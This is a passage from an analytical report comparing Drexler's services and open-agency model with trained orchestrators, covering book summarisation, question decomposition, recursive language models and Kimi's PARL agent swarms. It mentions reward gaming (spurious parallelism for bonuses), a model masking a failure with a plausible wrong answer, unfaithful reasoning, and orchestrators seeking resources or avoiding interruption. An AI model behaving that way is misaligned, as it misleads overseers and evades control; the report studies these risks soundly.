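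The split is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer Soares. For a hard enough invention, nearly all the difficulty may be in the third layer, which comes up with candidates worth testing. That would be the indivisible piece Wentworth warned about. If that layer has to do long and inventive planning, Drexler's case depends on whether it plans only within its task.

In 2019 Drexler could expect optimisation to remove many of the abilities a service didn't need. A translation system optimised for efficiency would be unable to plan a vehicle's route, so its developers wouldn't have to worry about how it used that ability. A service built from a language model starts with a wide range of abilities, and training it for a narrower job doesn't reliably remove the others. Drexler granted in 2023 that language models are far from reassuring here, because they can readily play the part of dangerous agents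 when prompted. Soares's objection is therefore stronger against the services developers actually build than against the ones Drexler first described. But being able to plan outside its task doesn't mean a model will tend to do so, and Drexler can still rely on the model's budget, its limited access and the other systems that check it.

### One model in many roles

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett objected that language models had turned out more unified than Drexler had led readers to expect. Drexler conceded most of this in 2023, when he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services. But he argued that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a particular job with some further training or just a prompt.

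The same year, Drexler proposed the open agency model, which fits language models much better. A person gives a goal to several generative models, which produce a variety of plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and most are thrown away. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He considers a single agent acceptable for narrow tasks like driving or playing board games, and intends the open agency for long projects that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

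An open agency addresses two familiar worries about AI agents: that an agent with its own goal may resist attempts to change it, and that an agent may hide its plan. In an open agency, people give a model its goal as a prompt and can change the goal by writing another. A model that writes a plan has to output it in a form that other systems can act on and people can often read. Drexler adds that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

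Drexler also says explicitly that the CAIS model describes roles and the relationships between them, regardless of which systems fill them. Large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. This answers Barnett's objection, because a unified technology can still fill separate roles.

Using copies of one model as proposers and critics also gives up some of the safety that the 2019 argument provided. Proposers and critics were supposed to have different histories and knowledge, but the copies share both, even if one is prompted to be a critic. Drexler answers that developers can make the copies differ through further training and prompting, and needn't give them persistent memory or let them communicate. Those are choices a designer can make, so his answer applies little to a system in which training has determined what information the parts pass to each other.

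Trained orchestration also fits the open agency badly. Drexler warns against merging planning, decision-making, project management, task performance, reporting and auditing into "a single opaque process". An orchestrator trained on final results merges at least the first three. It writes a plan, adopts it without comparing it with anyone else's, and manages the work. Its instructions to subagents are in readable text, which makes the process somewhat less opaque, but it still chooses its plan inside one network.

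### What he has written about trained orchestration

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler looks back over two years and 27 essays. He observes that systems with several components have become dominant, orchestration has become central, and so-called agentic workflows mostly organise work on tasks. He sees this as the direction his framework anticipated. He compares such systems to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where nobody understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole.

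Drexler supports the claim about components partly with a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. The statement came well before developers began training orchestrators in the way this report examines. Both a pipeline written by an engineer and a division of labour learned through reinforcement learning would count as compound systems, so the trend he describes doesn't distinguish between them.

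*Framework for a Hypercapable World* does not address orchestration that is itself trained. Its closest remark is that AI systems learn goal-directed behaviour from their data and from reinforcement learning on tasks, and that this doesn't give them a long-term goal that organises everything else. Drexler is describing AI systems in general and doesn't consider what happens when the task is to direct other systems. In the essay on open agencies, he allows that training from human feedback could fit a model to its role, but he doesn't discuss training several roles together.

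Drexler came closer to the subject of systems trained to split their own work in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected developers to use reinforcement learning for "managerial" systems as well as basic ones, as long as each system had a focused job. He also said that a system trained to serve other systems might perform tasks that nobody could identify, though he thought pressure to cut costs would keep those tasks from being both expensive and irrelevant to the systems' external purpose.

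The third is a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. The networks started out alike and, without being assigned specialities, came to specialise during training in what Drexler calls "peculiar" aspects of grammar and meaning. He took this as evidence that division of labour is so useful that it appears even when nobody asks for it, and he expected the incentive to divide labour to grow as tasks became broader.

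This is a tiny but real example of trained orchestration, and it supports only part of what Drexler wants. It shows that a trained system can divide its own work and benefit from doing so. But the manager and its specialists learned together from the same translation objective, and the specialists ended up with tasks that no engineer would have specified. One specialist's work would have been hard to check because its task was hard to describe.

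### What trained orchestrators would have to show

Delegation by itself is weak evidence for or against Drexler's view. He wrote that a black box performing a complex task would have to reproduce the structure of the task inside the box. Someone who expects a single powerful agent to outperform bounded services can also expect that agent to divide its work, for the same efficiency reasons. A high score from an orchestrator with a hundred subagents is therefore compatible with both views.

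Drexler presents the services model both as a description of where AI is going and as advice about how to build it, and evidence against one isn't always evidence against the other. If orchestrators trained together with their subagents clearly outperform anything people can assemble from separate parts, that is evidence against the description. The advice could still be good, but developers would have to give up some performance to follow it, which Drexler hoped they could avoid. The advice fails if services with bounded jobs start to behave like one agent once training has shaped how they work together.

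His premises suggest some fairly specific things to look for.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate components can compete | Subagents work about as well under an orchestrator they never trained with | Subagents do well only with the partners they trained with |
| Cost pressure removes off-task activity | With a charge for computing, trained systems do less unnecessary work at the same quality | Trained systems seek time, access or computing power that the task doesn't need |
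| Limits on information limit what a part can do | Subagents report what they find, including results that hurt the orchestrator's draft answer | Orchestrators learn to write instructions that give away the answer they want |
| Critics remain independent | Checkers go on rejecting bad work after training | Checkers approve more work while its accuracy stays the same |

The first test is easiest to run on systems like Kimi K2.5, where training changed only the orchestrator. The subagents are existing components, and a developer can put a different orchestrator in charge of them. When one model learns every role from a shared reward, it is much harder to identify a component to replace, and critics argue that such training produces a single optimiser whose roles are separate in name only.

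All four tests would also have to hold for longer jobs. A ten-minute literature review is bounded in Drexler's sense almost regardless of what the orchestrator does. Even with a deadline, a research programme that runs for months, with a large budget and permission to start new work, can give an orchestrator good reasons to gather resources and avoid interruption until it ends.

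## Language models following decompositions that people designed

To see how training on results changes the way models divide work, we need to compare models trained that way with systems in which people designed the division. In some, a designer fixed the split in advance and the model only carries out the pieces. In others, the model writes the split itself, but it learned how from examples that people wrote or selected. Almost nothing in these systems rewards a split for raising the score on the whole job. If they still lose information, or make mistakes that nobody can spot from one piece, reinforcement learning on final results isn't the cause.

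### Summarising a novel from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried factored cognition on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model, a version of GPT-3, could process about 1,500 words at a time, while the books they trained on averaged more than 100,000. A simple program cut each book into passages for the model to summarise. The program then joined ten or so summaries at a time for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary was left. Three rounds of joining were enough for books of several hundred thousand words. The model's input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, to keep the story continuous.

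The model first learned to imitate summaries that people had written. People then compared pairs of its summaries, a second model learned to predict which they would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to score well on those predictions. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which was a string of summaries at higher levels of the tree. Each summary counted as a separate task, and "no rewards propagate to other nodes of the tree", so a passage summary was not rewarded for making the final summary look good. This is process supervision with reinforcement learning inside each step, much as Drexler imagined for services.

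Splitting the task made supervision affordable. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had needed to read the whole book. The split also let readers trace a fact they doubted in the final summary down the tree to the original passage.

For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for the model to have seen them. Each reader wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too. On average the model did much worse than people, and its summaries often read like lists of events.

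Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, since a mistake at one level becomes part of the input to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The rest of the chapter makes this clear, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person who judged that summary against the same passage could easily have approved it. Ought's film review judges had the same trouble with quotations that meant something different in context.

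Wu and colleagues thought that a learned split might avoid some of these mistakes. They were less hopeful about themes, such as a growing resentment, that build up through details too minor to include in a chapter summary. More training on the upper levels of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary joining them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

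### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A tree of summaries lets people see where a statement came from. It's harder to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it actually led to the model's answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting questions makes the reasoning more faithful. They gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and had it reason in three ways.

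With ordinary chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another in the same context. With factored decomposition, it writes subquestions, answers them in fresh contexts that don't include the original question, and then uses the collected results to answer the original question. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Under factored decomposition, the model works out when The Shins formed in one context and when Paramore formed in another, and neither context mentions the comparison.

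The model wrote these subquestions itself, following 14 worked examples. The researchers wrote the examples by hand and kept adding to them to fix problems, such as subquestions that made no sense out of context.

Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested predictions that should hold if the written reasoning were the true one. They cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If the answer is usually the same after only a few steps, the remaining steps probably had little effect on it. They also planted a mistake in one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In a third test, the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct. The researchers never saw the model mention this hint in its reasoning, so any fall in accuracy came from an influence that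 the reasoning left out.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

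Answering subquestions in separate contexts did best on all three tests of faithfulness. The user's hint lowered the score more when the model answered subquestions in a single context than when it used ordinary chain of thought, so writing subquestions wasn't enough by itself. With separate contexts, the hint still lowered the score by 9.2 points, probably because the model that writes the subquestions has read it. A milder bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A", made little difference to any of the three methods.

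Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to answer through subquestions might narrow the gap, but they weren't sure.

The planted mistakes show that the answer depends on the written steps, but the steps may still omit other influences on it. Because of this dependence, genuine mistakes in the steps can also make the answer wrong. If a subagent in the iron review misreads a trial, an orchestrator that faithfully uses its report will get the wrong answer, though people can at least find the cause.

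### Giving the easy pieces to ordinary code

Some parts of a job don't need a language model. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, studied a program that edits 3D scenes from typed requests. The program must work out which objects the user means, which operation to apply and with what values, and whether the request contains several operations. Naming unlabeled objects is a separate task.

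Gowda tested nine models on 88 examples of these tasks. The smallest had 494 million parameters, and the largest were among Anthropic's strongest models. When the models did everything themselves, the smallest picked out the right objects 5% of the time and the best did so 68% of the time. Gowda then had ordinary code look up the objects and the operation wherever the request was clear, leaving the model to fill in the values and handle ambiguous cases. With this change, eight of the nine models scored 91% on picking out objects, and all nine scored 86% on choosing the operation.

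These scores match because the models had almost nothing to do with them. The code chose the objects in 31 of 32 operations and also chose the operation in 31 of 32. Gowda writes the code's part as

y = H(x),

where x is the request and H is the code. No model appears in the formula, so replacing the model cannot change y. The output of the whole system is

z = E(H(x), M(R(x, H(x)))),

where R works out what is left to do, the model M does it, and E checks and carries out the result. The choice of model matters only through M. It follows from the design that the scores will be equal on whatever the code handles, and the experiment tests how much it can handle and how well.

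The smallest model's overall score rose from 27% to 85%. Working alone, it had usually failed to write a command that the program could read. The strongest model's score rose only from 89% to 90%. On choosing the operation, six of the nine models had scored at least 95% by themselves, and all six fell to 86% when the code chose instead. So the code made the scores equal partly by limiting the stronger models.

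Scores for naming unlabelled objects still varied by model, from 67% for the smallest to 100% for the two strongest. There were only nine examples, so each correct answer adds 11 percentage points. The task is still important because the code can look up a part by name only if somebody has named it. Gowda acknowledges that people have to write and maintain those labels. The method suits file systems, databases and other collections of named things with a fixed set of operations. Gowda doesn't claim that it works for prose or unlabelled images.

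In the iron review, code could remove duplicate papers or reject trials below a given size once someone had entered the sizes in a table, but it couldn't determine whether the patients resembled the person asking. A lookup function meets both of the original hopes, because it is about as bounded as a service can be and a person can read it line by line. However, few people had worried about hidden plans in this kind of work. Gowda's evidence also comes from one program, and most of the stronger models ran only once.

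### A long prompt as a variable

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) designed the setting but let the model decide how to split a text. Normally the whole prompt goes into the model's context. In a recursive language model, or RLM, a Python session holds the prompt as a variable, and the model receives only a few facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model writes code, the session runs it, and the model receives a shortened version of anything the code prints. The code can search the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. The results stay in the session as variables until the model marks one as the final answer.

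Suppose the text is a list of thousands of questions and the task is to count those about a place. The model can write a loop that sends the questions to another model in batches, collects a label for each question and counts the labels in Python. A model that had to write out every subtask separately would have to write hundreds of instructions. In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls, but GPT-5-mini usually could not make further calls itself.

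Zhang and colleagues also tried the same setting without any calls to other models, which helps to separate the effect of the code from that of the recursion. These are the scores with GPT-5:

| Task | Whole text in context | Code, no calls | Code and one level of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions that draw on 1,000 documents | 0.0 (text too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 |
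| Labelling items and counting the labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Labelling items and finding matching pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On three of the four tasks, most of the improvement comes from the code. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, even scored higher on the first task using code without calls (66) than using code with one level of calls (56). The calls matter most when nearly every item needs a judgement about its meaning, which Python can't make. Zhang and colleagues saw models without calls rely on keywords instead. They conclude that the code environment makes long inputs manageable, while recursive calls help with dense ones.

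Results from OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, support this reading. Given the text as a file, it scored 94.0 on the 1,000 documents, slightly better than the RLM, but only 4.8 on matching pairs. Much of the RLM's success with long documents is therefore weak evidence about factored cognition, because a model that can search a text with a program doesn't have to read most of it.

Deeper recursion gave mixed results. GPT-5's score on matching pairs rose from 58 to 76 with three levels of calls, but Qwen3-Coder's score on labelling and counting fell from 48 to 26 when it went from one level to two. Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code, and with two levels the models it called did too.

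Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of the experiments with two other models, using texts short enough for current models to read whole. On labelling and counting, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the text directly, 60.0% with one level of calls and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0%, 42.1% and 33.7% in the same conditions. The 0% is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers but put them in the wrong format. Wang ran 20 questions only once in each condition, so only the large differences are informative.

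When Wang asked DeepSeek for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, with two levels of calls it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Those are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which had nothing to do with the text. DeepSeek hid the failure by giving a plausible answer from its general knowledge, where a person would probably have asked what the question meant.

### How much did the human guidance help?

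The researchers still influenced how these models split their work. Zhang and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the instructions improved both the first attempt at a split and the final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. Qwen3-Coder also needed a one-sentence instruction not to make too many calls, because without it the model would start thousands for simple tasks.

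Explicit advice made the biggest difference on a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them in the ordinary way, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints about how to break the problems up. In mathematics and computer science, however, it did far worse as an RLM when it had to find its own split, and the hints more than made up the loss. Its mathematics score fell from 26.0% in the ordinary way to 5.6% as an RLM, then rose to 32.0% with hints. The corresponding scores in computer science were 40.4%, 11.0% and 46.0%.

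### Learning to split from examples

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate good runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder attempted 750 long-document tasks as an RLM, producing 2,250 runs. The researchers discarded runs that scored zero or ended after a single turn, which left 1,072. They turned each step into a training example, with the run up to that point as the input and the code Qwen3-Coder wrote next as the output. They also used a program to fix common mistakes, such as marking the final answer incorrectly.

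The training covered only the top-level job of writing code and deciding what to send out. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that answering a call is ordinary work the model can already do. RLM-Qwen3-8B scored a median of 28% higher across the four tasks than the model without this training in the same setting, and ran more than three times as fast, even though the training examples came from other tasks.

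RLM-Qwen3-8B learned from splits chosen by Qwen3-Coder, whereas H′ in iterated amplification learned from a person's choice of subquestions. No person judged whether each of Qwen3-Coder's splits was sensible. The researchers discarded runs that scored zero, so results had a small influence on what the model learned. But they kept successful runs whether the subtasks were muddled or clear.

In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) put much more human design into the examples and removed the Python session. The model has one tool for reading part of a document and another for starting a fresh copy of itself with any instruction it writes. The copy returns only its final answer. Each copy can hold 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, while the documents are up to 320,000 tokens long.

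Models without special training used these tools badly. GPT-5.4 and others sometimes tried to read the whole document themselves and sometimes passed the original question to a subagent unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly, but started so many subagents that a 100-question test cost $300. Sandlund's explanation is that models have learned a great deal about writing code and very little about dividing work, so RLMs can use a skill the models already have. This is another reason to think that much of RLMs' performance comes from the code environment.

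Sandlund taught the model three patterns:

- *Tree reduce* is for questions where order doesn't matter. An agent gives each half of its range to a new copy, which does the same until the ranges are small enough to read. The agents then merge the results on the way back up.
- *Sequential fold* is for questions where order does matter, such as a running total that sometimes resets. An agent reads one slice, updates the total and hands it to a new copy along with the rest of the document.
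- *Delegation* deals with items that cross a boundary. An agent is responsible for every item that starts in its range, and reads a little further until it has the whole of the last one.

Sandlund trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to imitate the demonstrations, which Claude models generated. The hard part is asking the subagents for the right information. One training question is how many sections of a document contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. A section may be split between two agents, so the top agent has to ask for both counts for each section, not just which kind of sentence is more common. It also has to make sure that the instruction reaches the bottom of the tree intact.

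Sandlund reports that the trained model matches GPT-5.4 on labelling and counting once documents exceed 40,000 tokens, which is a generous reading of the results. The trained model was about 2 points ahead at 80,000 tokens, 9 behind at 160,000 and 1 behind at 320,000, with only 30 questions at each length. Still, it came fairly close to a frontier model that read the whole document at once, even though it had trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens.

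It did much worse at finding the most common words in a document, where its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. The agents send shortened lists of words and counts upward, so a word that is fairly common everywhere can disappear if it doesn't rank high enough in any one part. Wu and colleagues' summaries of novels lost slow-building themes in much the same way.

Sandlund considered using reinforcement learning instead, but thought the model would rarely find good ways of splitting a document by chance. It was also unclear what reward a subagent should get, a problem that later work on recursive agents addresses directly. Adding reinforcement learning after the demonstrations lowered the model's scores because the model settled on simpler strategies. Sandlund thought a better method with more computing power might still succeed.

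### The five questions

| | Carrying out a designed split | Imitating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the split? | People, through a program they wrote | The model, following examples that people designed or filtered |
| What may each part see and do? | It works on the input that the program supplies | It depends on the tools and on what the parent passes down |
| Can a person check a part on its own? | Yes, against the input it received | Often, if the parent wrote a self-contained instruction |
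| What does training reward? | For the book summaries, people's preference for that one summary | Similarity to the example |
| Do the parts share weights? | The book summaries all came from one model, while Gowda's lookups use no model | Sandlund's agents do, but an RLM can call a different model |

In Sandlund's system, a subagent can read any part of the document, and only its small context stops it from reading everything. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter system where each call reads only its own local context and returns only an answer. Even then, the parent can write a bias into the subtask. If the orchestrator of the iron review asks a subagent to "find the evidence that supplements help", giving the subagent a fresh context does little to correct that bias.

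Checking a part against its own input also doesn't show whether the parts fit together. The marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* was a reasonable reading of the passage, and a shortened word list can be accurate in what it includes. To find these mistakes, someone has to compare the pieces with the whole, which splitting the task was meant to avoid. We can't assume that Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results on faithfulness hold for current models. Zhang, Wang and Sandlund used much newer models but measured accuracy, so evidence on the faithfulness of current models has to come from research on monitoring their reasoning.

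The safety claim is better supported. In the book summarization work, no part could be rewarded for improving the final summary, and a model trained purely by imitation isn't rewarded for results at all. This removes one incentive for a part to pursue the overall goal, though imitation can also pass on unwanted behavior from the model that produced the examples. Both RLM-Qwen3-8B and Sandlund's model were trained on the output of larger models, whose own training the two projects didn't control.

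Wu and colleagues at first trained separate models to summarise passages and to summarise summaries, which is closer to Drexler's original picture of specialised services. A single model trained on both tasks worked better, so they used one from then on. There was therefore already a reason to share weights in 2021, even though people had designed every step.

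## Kimi K2.5, where only the orchestrator was trained

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the language model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a feature called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator decides whether and how to divide a job and creates its own subagents. The orchestrator learned to do this mainly through reinforcement learning on results, whereas the models in the previous section followed splits that people had designed or selected. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator during this process, not the subagents.

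According to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, the idea came from an employee who was trying to automate collecting stock-market information every day. After writing a hundred lines of if-else rules, she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand.

### How the training works

*Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot's Kimi Team, 2026) calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. The orchestrator receives a task and tools for searching the web, reading pages and running code. It also has two tools for delegating. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the subagent's role and limits. The other sends a written task to an existing subagent. The orchestrator can start many subagents at once.

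Each subagent runs on a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved earlier in training, and its weights stay fixed. The subagent works in its own context with its own search and browsing tools, and returns a single message. The orchestrator reads the messages, then creates more subagents, does some of the work itself, or answers.

During training, the orchestrator attempts each task several times, and the Kimi Team compares each attempt's score with the average. Training then adjusts only the orchestrator's choices, not the subagents' networks. It treats whatever a subagent writes as an observation, like a page returned by a search engine. To save computing power, the team began with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

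The Kimi Team give two reasons for freezing the subagents, neither of which has to do with safety. The first is credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. If the iron review reaches the wrong conclusion, one subagent may have misread a trial while the others did their work well. A review can also reach the right conclusion despite a misread trial. Giving every subagent the same reward would therefore penalize some good work and reward some mistakes. The second reason is that training is unstable when all the parts learn together, because the orchestrator has to adapt to subagents that keep changing.

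### Bonuses that fade away

If the reward depends only on the final answer, the orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team call serial collapse. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first may score better by working alone, and once it stops delegating, it can't learn to delegate better. Sandlund's document-reading agents also settled on simpler strategies under reinforcement learning.

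The Kimi Team therefore added a bonus for creating subagents. But this bonus encourages what they call spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without any meaningful split, just to collect the bonus. To discourage this, they added a second bonus for subtasks that the subagents finish. The full reward is

λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf,

where r_parallel rewards creating subagents, r_finish is the share of subtasks finished, and r_perf scores the result of the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over the course of training.

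The Kimi Team don't give the starting weights, but suppose both are 0.2 and each term runs from 0 to 1. An orchestrator that works alone and answers correctly earns 1. If it delegates as much as it can, all the subagents finish and the answer is correct, it earns 1.4, even if delegating didn't help. If it delegates as much as it can but no subagent finishes and the answer is wrong, it earns 0.2. Once the weights reach zero, these three attempts earn 1, 1 and 0.

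The second bonus depends on whether subagents finish their tasks, so an orchestrator could still earn it by assigning trivial ones. After the bonuses fade, trivial tasks earn no extra reward, but training does little to discourage them unless they slow the orchestrator down.

### Only the slowest branch counts

The Kimi Team discourage slow splits by limiting what they call critical steps. A step is an action such as a search or another tool call. A run has several stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The number of critical steps is

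Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t),

where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by subagent i. Only the subagent with the most steps in each stage counts, because the orchestrator has to wait for it.

Suppose in one stage the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 53 steps, but only 1 + 30 = 31 are critical. If the orchestrator had split the 30-step task evenly between two subagents, the total would still be 53, but only 1 + 15 = 16 steps would be critical.

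| Steps needed by the subagents | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 30 | 53 | 31 |
| 10, 12, 15, 15 (longest part halved) | 53 | 16 |
| 10, 6, 6, 30 (a shorter part halved) | 53 | 31 |

Adding subagents therefore helps only if it shortens the longest branch. This is a sensible way to reduce waiting, but the PARL reward has no term for total work. In the first row, the subagent that needs 10 steps could take 20 more without adding to the critical steps. Drexler expected that pressure to cut costs would remove activity a task doesn't need. Here that pressure falls mostly on the slowest subagent, though other parts of K2.5's training reward short outputs.

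### How much the swarm gained

The Kimi Team tested Agent Swarm on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp consists of research questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In WideSearch, the model fills in a table from many sources, and wrong and missing entries both lower the score. Moonshot's own set includes making large downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

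| | One agent | One agent that clears its history | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm beat a basic single agent by 17.8 points, but the basic agent failed any question on which it ran out of context. In the middle column, the single agent discards its history when its context gets too full, then continues. This crude fix recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points, leaving the swarm 3.5 points ahead. Most of the swarm's advantage over the basic agent could therefore come from having more context to work with, and little of it from dividing the question better.

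The swarm could also do far more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps, but each subagent it created could take up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls in total.

The Kimi Team don't compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that has the same tools, so their results can't show how much reinforcement learning improved the split. This comparison is important because a good arrangement for delegating can help a lot before any training, as Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *AORCHESTRA*. In their system, the orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and each subagent sees only the instruction and context that the orchestrator selects for it. With an untrained Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator, the system scored 80% on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. The best of the other agent systems they tested with the same model scored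 66%. The Kimi Team do show that accuracy on the training tasks rose along with the number of subagents working in parallel. This suggests that training helped, but for part of that time the bonus directly rewarded parallel work.

The clearest gain was in speed. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, and it saved the most time at the highest scores. The single agent's running time roughly quadrupled as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. A limit on critical steps should produce this kind of speedup.

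### The same orchestrator with other subagents

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, each with the same pool of six smaller models as subagents, none of them Kimi models. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer by itself, and part of the task was hidden from it, so its score depended heavily on how well it delegated.

Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 and came ninth, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. K2.5 did well at tracing the cause of a computer fault and at a treasure hunt, where it came second. But it scored only 12.1 on tasks from WideSearch, compared with 38.7 for GPT-5.4. K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. K2.5 may have learned to start subagents more readily than to divide work well. The setup was also unfamiliar to K2.5, which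 in Moonshot's system can use tools itself and works with subagents built from Kimi models.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well the orchestrators split tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Combining results got the lowest grades overall. PARL gives bonuses for creating and finishing subtasks but rewards combining only through the final score.

Still, the results support Drexler's claim that separate components can compete, since an orchestrator can make good use of subagents without training with them. The best subagent in the pool averaged 24.4 working alone. Even K2.5 got more than that out of these models, and GPT-5.4 got about twice as much.

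### Kimi K2.6 and later versions

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and kept PARL. According to Kimi's launch post, K2.6 raises the maximum from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 86.3, and a single agent that cleared its history scored 83.2. The swarm's lead was 3.1 points, about the same as the previous 3.5, even though it could use three times as many subagents. Moonshot AI's help page has different BrowseComp figures, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a swarm, with no explanation of the difference.

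K2.6 also came with an early version of Claw Groups, in which the orchestrator coordinates people and outside agents. These agents can run any model and use their own tools and long-term memory. If one fails or stalls, the orchestrator gives its task to another or writes new subtasks. Drexler would probably approve of mixing models, which makes shared blind spots less likely, and of including people, who can refuse a bad instruction. But he also relied on components having no persistent memory and few ways to communicate, and Claw Groups lack both safeguards.

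Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. According to Kimi's post on K3, its context holds a million tokens, about four times as many as K2.6's, so one agent can do more before it fills its context. This weakens one reason for splitting work, but it doesn't reduce waiting time. Kimi's website offers Swarm with K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot unveiled a further-trained version in October.

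### Who chose the split, and what each part can do

The orchestrator chooses how to split each task, and training favours the splits that lead to good answers within the step limit. The Kimi Team still had some influence over these choices, because it wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish in time, such as searches across many independent sources. The instructions didn't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, but doing so helped it finish these tasks in time.

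People or their documents can also influence a split more directly. In the Kimi Team's longest example, the orchestrator receives 24 hours of video-game recordings in 32 files and creates one subagent for each file. In its reasoning, it cites an instruction file that calls for parallel subagents whenever a video is larger than 25 megabytes, so part of the split came from a written rule rather than a learned decision.

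Each subagent has a fresh context, a step limit and one message to send back, so a subagent that reads one iron trial doesn't automatically learn what the other subagents found. But subagents can search the web, and in the video example they also saved their results in a shared folder that the orchestrator read afterwards, so the single message is not always the only way information gets out.

The orchestrator receives a subagent's output without the full record of how the subagent produced it, which keeps the orchestrator's context small. If the subagent read only the abstract of a trial but reported on the whole paper, the orchestrator might have no way to tell. A person could read the full record if the operator kept it, but at ten seconds a step, a job with 4,000 steps would take about 11 hours.

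Some of the subtasks are easy to check separately. In the video example, one subagent had to cut a ten-second clip, and the orchestrator gave it the source file, the start and end times, the output file and even the command to use. Subtasks are much harder to check in another Moonshot AI example, where a swarm wrote a 100-page literature review from 40 papers, with one subagent for each chapter. Checking a chapter means reading the papers behind it, whereas Ought's version of the iron review asked narrow questions about one trial at a time. The PARL reward doesn't favour Ought's kind of split, even if it would be much easier for a person to supervise. People can at least read subtasks written in ordinary language, but whether they can trust the messages between agents is a separate problem.

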